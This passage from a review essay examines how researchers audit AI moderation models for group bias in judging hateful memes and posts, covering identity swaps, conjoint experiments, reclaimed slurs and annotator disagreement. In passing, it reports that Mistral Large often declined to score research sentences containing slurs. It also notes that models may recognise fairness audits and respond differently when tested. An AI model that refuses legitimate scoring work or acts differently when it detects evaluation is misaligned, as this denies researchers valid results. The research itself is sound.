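| Always answering "hateful" | 32.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

Pixtral has the highest accuracy of the five models on FBHM but is the least useful. Two thirds of the test memes are hateful, so always answering "hateful" would beat Pixtral on accuracy and come close on macro-F1. The other four models label fewer memes hateful, but they hardly distinguish hateful memes from harmless ones; GPT-5-mini, for example, flagged about the same share of each.

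Bhaskar and colleagues fairly describe these scores as near random. The evidence is weaker for their claim that the scores prove models rely on shortcuts specific to older datasets, such as associations with particular groups. When they trained Qwen3 on Hateful Memes, its macro-F1 on that dataset rose from 68.3 to 74.1, while its FBHM score barely changed, from 46.0 to 45.5. Qwen3 did just as badly on FBHM without this training, so the training can't be the main cause of the low score, though the model may have learned similar shortcuts earlier.

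A simpler explanation is that the harmless memes in FBHM are unusually hard to classify. Many contain a group's name alongside words such as "hate", or use lettering associated with attempts to evade moderation. A model that flags 73 per cent of them would not necessarily flag as large a share of ordinary harmless memes. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4V rarely flagged harmless memes in the Hateful Memes test set but missed many hateful ones. Error rates on these test sets are a poor guide to error rates on a platform, where most posts are neither hateful nor designed to look hateful.

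### Which memes the models got wrong

The researchers automatically grouped the models' wrong verdicts by the memes' images and text. In every model they analysed, the largest cluster of false alarms consisted of memes with distorted lettering. One template combines a group's name with the phrase "in full ass Sunday mode", written in a jumble of capital and small letters. GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 39 memes in this cluster. The researchers think the distortion hides the friendly meaning but leaves the group's name readable. Testing the same memes with normal lettering would show whether they are right.

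The models also flagged counterspeech, such as a meme about a group's "haters" trying to catch up, and ironic praise, such as the claim, with censored swearing, that a group never disappoints. Bhaskar and colleagues consider the false alarms on counterspeech the most serious for fairness, because removing such posts silences people defending the group.

The misses were more varied. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3's largest cluster of misses came from memes that used computer colour codes in place of "white" and "black", while GPT-4.1-mini's came from a joke about men's shopping habits. Misses also recurred on hate phrased as its opposite. The text of one meme is a statement that we must not be against a group, followed by "But it's opposite day". Another is a message congratulating someone for not being like those "phobic guys", and GPT-5-mini missed 44 memes in that cluster.

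These counts exaggerate how many separate mistakes the models made. Each base meme has ten versions, so 39 false alarms could come from only four base memes. The 1,500 harmless test memes are likewise 150 memes in ten versions each. A confidence interval calculated as if they were 1,500 independent items will be too narrow.

The clusters also explain model errors that don't differ between groups. For example, a model that flags all ten versions of a counterspeech meme is reacting to the mention of any group at all, which is a serious fault in a moderation system.

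The study shows differences between groups in a radar chart of Qwen3's macro-F1. With 32 worked examples in the prompt, the model scored around 40 to 50 across the groups, which the researchers call "severe, community-specific performance bottlenecks". But each group has only 300 hateful and 150 harmless test memes. On ten independent samples of that size, a model with Qwen3's overall error rates would typically get scores that spread over about 7 points by chance. The ten groups share the same base memes, so the spread due to chance should be somewhat smaller. Counting the verdicts that changed between versions of the same meme would show whether the model treats the groups differently, and FBHM is well suited to such a count.

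### Whether the label survives the swap

Comparing versions of a meme that target different groups only works if the correct verdict is the same for every group. A joke that depends on a stereotype about one group may be meaningless about another. Bhaskar and colleagues started with about 800 candidate templates and kept the 500 that all four researchers agreed would work across the groups. Two experts then independently classified the 500 base memes, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.84).

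This check covered only the base memes, not their other versions. Another researcher later reviewed 200 test memes, agreeing with 188 of the labels, calling eight borderline and disagreeing with four. Most of the labels therefore seem sound, but a sample drawn from across the test set can't show whether all ten versions of a particular meme deserve the same label. Two of the disagreements were over memes about Jewish and men's issues that were labelled hateful, which the reviewer read as criticism of institutions that ignored those issues.

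Some swaps also change more than the target group. In one template, women go shopping and buy "another tote bag", while men buy "another gaming mouse". If a model flagged only the version about women, an auditor couldn't tell whether the group or the item made the difference. The jokes are also mild. FBHM counts them as hateful because they stereotype a sex, but the definition in the prompt lists dehumanising speech, statements of inferiority and calls for exclusion, so a model could follow it and still answer "not hateful".

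The safest approach is to label each version of a meme separately, ideally with annotators who don't see the other versions, and to compare groups only on base memes whose versions all receive the same label. The remaining base memes are still worth testing, but a change in the model's verdict between their versions may be correct.

### An identity swap in text

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, November 2026) shows how much this kind of control can change the result for text. Wang and Song used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases built largely from templates with a slot for the group. Of the 553 templates that name a group, they kept the 421 that exist for all seven groups and have the same label for each, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. Most of the rest involve reclaimed slurs, or slurs that also have an innocent meaning, and exist only for some groups.

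In September 2026 they tested four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful items and accuracy on harmless items) above 95 per cent.

For each group, Wang and Song calculated an excess error rate:

excess = average over templates of (error for this group − share of the other six groups with an error)

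The error is 1 if the model gets the sentence wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model misses a hateful sentence about women and also misses the version about one of the other six groups. That template contributes 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, to the excess for women. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers resampled whole templates, which kept the seven versions of each sentence together.

Without this control, GLM flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6 per cent for any other group. But 8 of the 13 false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set contains only for some groups. On the shared templates, the excess was 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. There are 28 such intervals for harmless statements, covering seven groups for each of four models, so one or two would be expected to exclude zero by chance. There is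 therefore little evidence that GLM treats the same harmless sentence differently when it is about Black people, though it may still wrongly flag Black users who use reclaimed slurs.

Gaps in missed hate held up much better:

| Model | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) | Excess with a definition in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 6.7 (4.1 to 9.6) |
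| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.5) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 1.5 |

MiniMax had no clear gap between target groups. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or nearly 10 per cent, compared with an average of about 1.5 per cent for the other groups. It did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", treating it as dislike of an individual, but it labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

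Some of these labels may no longer be right when one target group is swapped for another. GLM missed a threat to murder "that woman" but caught the same threat against "that trans person". HateCheck labels both as hateful. But "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to a trait the speaker didn't need to mention, so a reader could reasonably see the first as a threat against one person and the second as group hatred. This can't explain the whole gap, though, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

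Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, may have narrowed the gap but did not close it. The excess fell for both Hy4 and DeepSeek, but the changes were within the margin of error. The definition covers national origin but does not mention immigration status. With it in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 more hateful statements about immigrants, and its stated reason was that the definition did not list them. The excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An auditor who puts a definition in the prompt should therefore check that it names every group in the test.

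MiniMax also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 counterspeech sentences, which quoted hate speech to challenge it. These errors were spread evenly across the target groups. FBHM's results suggest that vision-language models make the same mistake with memes.

### From sentences to pictures

Wang and Song's method works for memes with little change. An auditor can keep the base memes whose label holds for every group, calculate each group's excess error within them, and resample whole base memes to get the intervals. Their numbers may not hold for memes, since the study tested only text and four models. An auditor also can't use MAMI to test whether vision-language models miss more hate against women than against other groups, because all its hateful memes target women.

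Changing only the target group is also harder in a picture than in a sentence, where an auditor can replace a word. Replacing the person in a photograph changes the expression, the clothes and often the setting too, any of which might affect the verdict. Using several photographs for each group would help, because the auditor could measure how often the verdict changes between two pictures of the same group. A difference between groups is weak evidence of bias unless it is larger than this variation within groups.

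Asking the model separately whom the meme is about also helps explain its errors. A model may miss an attack because it did not recognise a headscarf or a flag, or because it recognised the group and judged the attack acceptable. Both count equally towards the error rate, but the first is a problem of perception and the second is closer to what most people mean by bias.

### Politics, religion and extremism

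Moderation systems also judge attacks on people whom hate speech rules may not protect, such as political camps. The largest comparison covers text only. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups, from religions and races to anti-vaxxers and "woke people". Most sentences combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a hateful phrase, often adding a call to exclude or harm the group. Seven systems, including chat models that have since been replaced, each gave every sentence a hate score from 0 to 1.

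Scores for hateful sentences were highest on average when the target was a sexual orientation (0.82), a race (0.79) or a gender (0.77), and lowest for interest groups (0.50). The systems also disagreed widely about the same sentences. For "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. Fasching and Lelkes see this as evidence that the choice of system determines what people may say, but the range mixes two things: how strict a system is in general, and how it treats that group. Comparing two groups within the same system separates them:

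| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Google Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |

Mistral's service gave nearly everything a high score, so its 0.943 for "woke people" does not show that it protects them more than other groups. The gap between the two groups' scores was by far the largest for OpenAI's service. Whether that gap is a bias depends on the policy the platform wants to enforce. It would be defensible under a policy that protects religion but not political views, and the researchers deliberately gave the chat models no definition.

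The same score could also be flagged by one service and not the other, because Mistral's appeared to flag sentences that scored above about 0.63 and OpenAI's those above about 0.40. The comparison is less precise than the huge number of sentences suggests, since they all recombine the same 55 hateful phrases and 70 calls to action. It is further complicated by refusals, as Mistral Large, the seventh system, often declined to score sentences that contained slurs.

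The systems disagreed more clearly on the harmless sentences. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. OpenAI's low score is right if the question is whether the sentence attacks its subject. But many platforms would want to remove praise for the Klan as support for a hateful organisation, and a platform that relied on OpenAI's score to find extremist propaganda would miss a great deal. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the two researchers are extending the study to compare the systems' scores with people's judgements.

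The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how six chat models handled anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist material. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats run between August and October 2025. Image interpretation was one of five types of task. Tom's Guide reported that Claude had the highest overall score, 80 out of 100, and Grok the lowest, 21.

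The models generally handled familiar anti-Jewish claims, such as Holocaust denial, best and extremist material worst. They did best on survey questions and worst when summarising documents, so their average for images falls between the two. The overall scores combine all five tasks, so they can't show which model judges antisemitic images best.

ADL's scores also combine recognising harmful ideas with countering them, so they aren't error rates. A model that recognised an antisemitic picture but didn't argue against it could lose points. The anti-Zionist category depends on where ADL draws the line between antisemitism and criticism of Israel, which is disputed. A high score for countering antisemitism doesn't rule out false alarms on harmless Jewish subjects, like the Anne Frank tribute that SAFE-MEME-H flagged. Measuring those false alarms would require harmless pictures of Jewish life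 and history, matched with similar pictures of other groups.

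## Testing whether the poster's identity changes the verdict

Swapping the group that a meme attacks shows whether a model protects some groups more than others. An auditor can also keep the content the same and change who appears to have posted it. A model would be hard to defend if it passed a complaint about a bad film when the profile picture showed a White man but flagged the same complaint when the picture showed a Black man. But if the post contains a slur that Black people have reclaimed, a sensible moderator might want the verdict to depend on who posted it.

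### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, researchers make simulated posts and vary their attributes independently and at random, such as the slur, the poster's race and gender, the profile picture and the number of likes. Posts by Black and White posters then contain the same mix of slurs and topics on average, so a difference in how often a model flags them must come from the poster's identity or from chance. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) argued for using the method in political science to estimate the effects of several attributes from one experiment.

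The usual measure is the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines formally. For the poster's race, it is:

effect = average over the other attributes of (chance of flagging with a Black poster − chance of flagging with a White poster)

In this invented example, each kind of language appears in a third of the posts:

| Language in the post | Black poster: flagged | White poster: flagged | Difference, in points |
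| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No slur | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Racist slur | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Reclaimed slur | 40% | 70% | −30 |
| Average | 45% | 55% | −10 |

Changing the poster from White to Black lowers the chance of flagging by 10 percentage points on average, but the whole drop comes from the posts with the reclaimed slur. The average therefore depends on the mix of posts. If half of the posts contained the reclaimed slur and the other two kinds made up a quarter each, the average drop would be 15 points for the same model.

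*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that an average effect of zero can be even more misleading, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the model in the table also flagged 35 per cent of Black posters' messages without slurs. Its average for Black posters would rise to 55 per cent, matching the average for White posters. The model would look fair overall, but it would flag messages without slurs seven times as often when the poster was Black.

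A simpler test would show the model two copies of a post with different names and faces, but such a test is easy to recognise. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) covers AI decisions such as shortlisting candidates. The models always called a tie when candidates differed only in race or gender, but they also did so when the only difference was an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. When asked about the irrelevant version, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models called ties because the content was identical or because they recognised an audit. The purpose of the test is less obvious when the posts differ in many ways at once.

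The same study found that an option's position could affect the verdict about as much as demographics did. An auditor who always put the Black poster second might mistake the effect of position for racial bias, so the order should be random too.

### Davidson's simulated posts

The main study of this kind appeared in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, ran a series of conjoint experiments on vision-language models and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. A companion paper, Davidson's *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (2025), has the same number of participants and describes the posts in detail. Each is an image that looks like a screenshot from X, with these attributes:

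| Attribute | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Slur | None, generic insult, sexist, homophobic, racist, reclaimed, anti-White |
| Cursing | With or without |
| Text | 50 templates, ten each on sports, politics, entertainment, work and everyday life |
| Poster | 50 profiles, ten each for Black women, Black men, White women, White men and anonymous accounts |
| Reply | None, agreeing or disagreeing |
| Likes | 0 to 5, or 25 to 50 |

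There are 210,000 posts, one for each possible combination. The racist slur is the n-word, and the reclaimed one is the same word respelled to end in "a". Davidson chose first names that people in an earlier survey had strongly associated with a particular race and gender, and paired them with computer-generated faces. Using ten profiles per group makes it less likely that the result depends on one unusual face.

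The experiment is a limited test of reclaimed slurs because every text had to make sense with any of the slurs, so the reclaimed slur appears where other versions have an insult. A Black poster who uses it may still be insulting someone, just not in a racist way. The profiles also don't show sexual orientation, so the experiment can't test whether a homophobic slur gets a different verdict when a gay person uses it.

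Participants saw two posts at a time and chose the one more likely to violate a policy based on X's rules on hateful conduct. The policy bans attacks on people over characteristics such as race, gender and sexual orientation. It also expresses particular concern about abuse that silences historically marginalised people, but has no rule for reclaimed slurs. A model could therefore reasonably take the policy as a reason to consider who is speaking.

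Participants had to choose one post from each pair, so "flagged" here means "chosen over the other post". They choose exactly half of the posts even if all of them are harmless, so the results can't provide a false positive rate. A forced choice can also magnify a slight preference. If a model always picked the Black poster's post from a pair of harmless posts, the measured effect would be very large, even though the model might flag neither post if it saw them separately.

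The companion paper analyses 29,664 pairs from the human experiment. These should include about 3,400 posts with a reclaimed slur and a Black poster, and about as many with a White poster, which is enough to estimate the difference between the two groups to within two or three percentage points.

The larger, more advanced models took context into account and agreed closely with people. Davidson also found pervasive biases that made verdicts depend too much on the poster's demographic group or on particular words, and these were worse in smaller models. An earlier version of the study, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, tested only GPT-4o, whose decisions matched people's particularly well on the norms for reclaimed slurs.

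Agreeing with people does not prove that a model is fair. If the participants judged Black posters more harshly for ordinary posts, a model that copied them would score well despite sharing their bias. The participants were all American adults who used social media, so a model that agrees closely with them also reflects American norms about these words.

Some models were especially responsive to visual signs of identity. The earlier version reports that GPT-4o gave more nuanced evaluations when it had both visual and written cues than when it had only one kind. But extra sensitivity to a face may improve a model's verdicts on reclaimed slurs while making its verdicts on ordinary complaints worse.

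Prompts could make the models more sensitive to context but could not make them ignore it. A platform that wants its verdicts not to depend on the poster therefore can't rely on telling the model to disregard race and gender. Removing the name and profile picture before the model sees the post would be safer, although the text may still contain clues to the poster's identity.

Results from other tasks are a poor guide to how a person's face will affect a model's moderation decisions. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited only the faces in real photographs and tested five models on several kinds of decision. The models still treated groups differently, but the size and direction of the differences varied considerably between tasks. Some edits may also have changed a person's apparent age or expression.

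### Which decisions are hard

In the companion paper, Davidson used the posts to study which decisions take the most effort. He timed the participants. For three leading models of mid-2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4), he counted the tokens, or small units of text, in the reasoning they generated before answering.

The models generated more reasoning for the pairs that took people longer. People took 1.24 seconds longer for each one-standard-deviation increase in the length of Grok's reasoning, and the other models gave similar results. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither had one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer and each model's reasoning grew by more than one standard deviation. The median human time for all pairs was 11.2 seconds.

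Whether the slurs match probably explains about half of the overall association. They match in roughly one pair in seven, and the extra time and reasoning for those pairs would produce an association of about 0.6 seconds per standard deviation. So people and models both slow down when the slurs match and can't decide the choice, but the association is much weaker evidence that they weigh the remaining details the same way.

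Gemini's written reasoning suggests that those details include the poster's identity, the topic and the number of likes. When two posts were equally offensive, Gemini typically classed both as breaking the policy and then compared them on such details. Identity may therefore matter most in close cases, and an average over all posts would understate its effect there. But a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, so the effect still has to be measured from the verdicts.

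Davidson suggests that platforms could use long reasoning to pick out posts for human review. The forced choice between two posts makes this hard to judge, because people were slowest when both posts contained no offensive term or both contained an anti-White slur. Two harmless posts are easy to approve separately but difficult to rank. The method would also miss errors made with little reasoning. A model that automatically flagged every reclaimed slur would decide quickly and often be wrong, and none of those posts would reach a human reviewer.

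### Race in words and in faces

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, compared the effect of naming a person's race and gender with that of showing a face. Their prompts asked how a Black man, for example, or the person in the photograph would rate a text. The reworded prompts they used as a check also made the persona a reader, not the poster. The experiment therefore tests whom a model expects to take offence, which is a different question from Davidson's. They nonetheless describe the results as judgements of a text attributed to the persona.

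Four open models, Gemma3-12B, LLaVA-13B, Llama3.2-Vision-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rated 1,500 texts for offensiveness and 1,500 for politeness. One condition showed the poster in a photograph, and the other used a phrase such as "Black woman" instead. The 300 photographs were of Asian, Black and White people with neutral expressions, half men and half women. The models chose from five ratings, such as "not offensive at all" and "very offensive".

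When the prompt stated the reader's race in words, most of the models predicted "very offensive" more often for Black readers than for others. The gap was especially large for Gemma. Gemma and LLaVA also predicted harsher politeness ratings for Black readers, while Qwen tended to predict "somewhat polite" and "very polite" for Asian readers. The differences were generally smaller with photographs but didn't disappear. Gender effects were less consistent. Gemma predicted "barely polite" more often for men when the prompt named the gender, but more often for women when it included a photograph of a face.

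Misread faces could explain part of the smaller gap with photographs. When Kamruzzaman and Kim asked the models to identify race, Llama recognised 76 per cent of the Black faces and LLaVA 79 per cent. But Gemma recognised 99 per cent, and its gap narrowed too. A more likely reason is that the phrase "a Black man" gives the model only race and gender, while a photograph also shows age, hair and expression. Since posts on social media rarely state the poster's race, the results with photographs are probably closer to real use.

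A model can predict different reactions from different imagined readers without being biased. If Black people found these texts more offensive on average, a model that predicted this would be right. Kamruzzaman and Kim's standard for fairness includes agreement with real people of the same background, so they compared the models' predictions with human ratings. Adding race and gender to the prompt rarely improved agreement and sometimes reduced it. This is better evidence of stereotyping than the gaps between imagined readers, because the models changed their predictions for different groups, usually without making them more accurate.

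Agreement also varied with the raters' race and gender. On politeness, the models agreed most with Asian raters and least with Black raters, and more with women than with men. On offensiveness, agreement was often lower for Black than for White raters when the prompt named their race. Photographs narrowed that gap, and for Gemma they reversed it. With photographs, agreement on offensiveness was highest for Black women and lowest for Black men, so combining the two groups into one figure would have hidden the largest difference.

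### Who can use a reclaimed slur

The best argument for considering the poster is that a text-only verdict already contains an assumption about who is speaking. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) or the b-word. They asked 21 annotators from the communities that had reclaimed these words whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech. The annotators were told to assume first that the post's author belonged to the group, then that the author did not. For the n-word and the f-word, they tended to want fewer posts reported when the author belonged to the group.

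The researchers compared these answers with scores from Google's Perspective service, which received only the text and so scored a post the same way whoever wrote it. For posts with the n-word, the scores were much closer to the annotators' answers if the author was an outsider. The average difference between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 for outsiders and 0.42 for Black authors. No post with the n-word scored below 0.40.

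Newer systems also struggle when they know nothing about the author. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave the same posts to eight AI systems, including GPT-4o and four moderation models. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority on whether a slur was reclaimed ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, and was lowest for the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed by Black communities.

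The test probably exaggerates that failure. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the prompts didn't include this information. The annotators also disagreed about whether a slur was reclaimed. Their agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, on a scale where 0 is chance. The models did best on the b-word, where agreement was highest, and worst on the n-word, where it was no better than chance. But this doesn't justify the results from WildGuard, a model built to check conversations with chatbots, which flagged every reclaimed example.

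Explaining reclaimed slurs in the prompt helped some systems and hurt others. Google's ShieldGemma had the largest gain, after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to this general leniency rather than a better ability to distinguish the two uses.

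The case for equal treatment is also strong. Two people who post the same words can reasonably expect the same penalty. A rule that depends on race also requires the platform to decide what race each of them is. A model that guesses from a name or face will sometimes be wrong, and the people it misjudges will lose posts that others could keep. Anonymous users would not benefit from the exception, and a hostile user could exploit it by stealing a profile picture. Chance and colleagues think that moderating posts without knowing who wrote them has serious limits, but they oppose predicting identity because it would support surveillance.

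Belonging to a group also doesn't settle whether someone can use its slurs. One trans person told the researchers that they didn't reclaim the f-word, because they saw it as a word for gay men who aren't trans. Even when the annotators assumed that the poster belonged to the group, they agreed only slightly on which posts a model should report.

Much of the conflict disappears if equal treatment means applying the same rule to everyone. A platform could let members of any group use slurs for their own group when they do so without hostility. The rule would cover Black people using the respelled n-word and women using the b-word. How a model should establish membership remains in dispute. Relying on what posters choose to say about themselves, and on how they use the word, avoids most of the objections to guessing from faces. The annotators' answers about reporting depended partly on whether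 the use was derogatory and whether the slur was aimed at the speaker, and a model can often judge both from the text.

Under such a rule, an auditor could classify the main results like this:

| Result, with the rest of the post unchanged | Context or bias |
| --- | --- |
| The model flags a friendly reclaimed slur less often when the poster belongs to the group | Context |
| It makes this exception for one group but not for another that has reclaimed a slur | Bias |
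| It flags a post with no slur more often when the poster is Black | Bias |
| It flags a racist threat less often when the poster is Black | Bias |

If the platform bans all slurs no matter who uses them, the first result is also bias. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) lists the model, the platform's policy and the sample decisions in the prompt as possible causes of a difference in verdicts. Rerunning the experiment with a different policy or without the sample decisions would help separate these causes.

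The auditor should report the effect of the poster's identity separately for each kind of language, because the first and third results in the table can cancel each other out in an average. The third result may also affect more people. Most posts contain no slur, so even a small bias against Black posters' ordinary messages could lead to more removals than a large error on reclaimed slurs.

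## Comparing models with people who disagree

Most audits score a model against the majority vote of a few annotators, and even Davidson's experiment measured what people chose on average. When people disagree about a meme, an average or a majority label doesn't show how close the vote was or who voted each way.

### What a majority label hides

Suppose three of five annotators call a meme hateful. By majority vote, the reference label is "hateful", just as it would be if all five had agreed. A model that answers "not hateful" makes one error in either case, although in the first its answer matches that of two annotators. If only two of the five call the meme hateful, the label becomes "not hateful" and doesn't show whether those two belong to the group that the meme attacks.

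When people are closely divided over a meme, its majority label can easily change with the choice of annotators. If 60 per cent of people would call a meme hateful, a randomly chosen panel of five will have a majority against that label 32 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent would call it hateful, this happens only 1 per cent of the time.

This instability can look like bias. If the hateful memes about one group were all of the 60 per cent kind and those about another were all of the 90 per cent kind, a model that always gave the most common answer would disagree with 32 per cent of the labels for the first group and 1 per cent for the second, even though it treated both groups the same way. An auditor should check how often annotators disagree about the memes for each group before comparing the model's errors.

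Annotators often disagree systematically about the right label for a meme, which researchers call human label variation. MAMI's annotators agreed only moderately about misogyny. Agreement was lower for the 3,984 Spanish and English memes in EXIST 2025, a competition on detecting sexism, where six annotators labelled each meme. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28 on whether a meme was sexist.

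For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a statement followed from a text or from a matching image. People disagreed less with the image than with the text for some items, and more for others. Vision-language models matched the spread of human answers less well with images than with text.

### Measuring agreement and spread

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, and it works even if some items have more annotators than others:

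alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If five annotators split three to two on a meme, six of their ten pairs disagree, so the observed disagreement for that meme is 0.6. If the annotators split this way on half of a large dataset and agree completely on the rest, the average disagreement is 0.3. When half of all the answers are "hateful", two answers picked at random will disagree half of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 0.4. Alpha is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

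Alpha describes the annotators. To compare a model with them, an auditor can use the Brier score:

Brier score = average over items of (model's probability of "hateful" − share of people who answered "hateful")²

The model's probability can be the share of repeated runs in which it answers "hateful". For the meme with the three-to-two split, the human share is 0.6. A model that answers "hateful" in all five runs scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. One that does so in three runs scores 0, a perfect match, and one that never does scores 0.36. Comparing only with the majority label doesn't distinguish the first two models, because each model's most common answer matches that label.

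### Removed TikTok posts

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) used these measures to test six open models on 300 removed TikTok posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. The posts come from PoliTok-DE, a collection of German political TikToks. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each post, including whether it was intolerant. *PoliTok-DE* (Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues, 2025) defines intolerance as denying others equal status and refusing to accept different perspectives, cultures or ideas, which is broader than most definitions of hate speech.

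Agreement was high on whether a post was political (an alpha of 0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). It was only 0.48 on intolerance, well below the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggests as a minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement on the two entertainment questions was 0.55 for whether a post was fun and 0.38 for whether it was thought-provoking or inspiring.

The researchers ran each model five times per post. They used majority labels for the questions with high agreement, and Alibaba's largest model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, did best on the Saxony question, with an F1 score of 0.84 against 0.40 for the 7B version. For the other three questions, they calculated Brier scores, where lower is better:

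| Model | Intolerant | Fun | Thought-provoking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

On intolerance, the medium-sized model in each family matched the spread of human answers better than the largest. With 300 posts, chance is unlikely to explain either gap. But the pattern doesn't hold for the other two questions, where Qwen 72B beat Qwen 7B. One explanation the researchers offer is that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, so they give the same answer in every run even when people are divided.

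The medium models' lower Brier scores on intolerance don't prove that they recognise when people disagree. About 80 per cent of the annotators' answers were "no", so a model that answered "no" to every post would score roughly 0.15, better than every model in the table except Qwen 7B. Qwen 7B may have done well partly because it rarely answers "yes". On the questions with high agreement, it missed 28 per cent of the political posts and 44 per cent of those about Saxony. Publishing how often each model answered "yes" would help to show whether the scores reflect a tendency to answer "no".

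Each post also had only one to four annotators, 2.57 on average. A post with one annotator looks unanimous, and a post with two can only have a share of 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The results come from a small dataset about one German election, so they are weak evidence about how model size affects judgements of hateful memes in general.

### Thirty groups judge the same images

With a larger panel, researchers can see who disagrees. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited raters from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity for the DIVE dataset, described in *Whose View of Safety?*, and kept 637 of them after quality checks. The raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. People from 20 to 30 of the combinations rated each image. They scored harm to themselves and harm to others from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

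| Raters | Average harm to self | Average harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

The groups differed more about harm to themselves than about harm to others. Differences between age groups were tiny. The researchers also simulated safety reviews, comparing a panel of five raters from one ethnic group with a panel of five from everyone else. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel would probably pass.

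Most of the disagreement was nevertheless between individuals rather than between groups. A Black rater had a 57 per cent chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.24 among all raters, and only 0.33 among Black raters aged 18 to 27, who agreed more than any other combination of age and ethnicity. Agreement was low partly because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier reviewers, so people would probably agree more about ordinary images.

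The ethnic categories are also broad. "East Asian" includes people from the Middle East, and "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so DIVE can't show how people in most other countries would judge the images.

Rastogi and colleagues then asked a small, 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to score the images. They compared its scores with each group's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.024 without demographic information and 0.23 when the prompt told the model to take the perspective of someone in the group, such as an Asian woman from Generation X. Adding sample ratings made no further difference on average.

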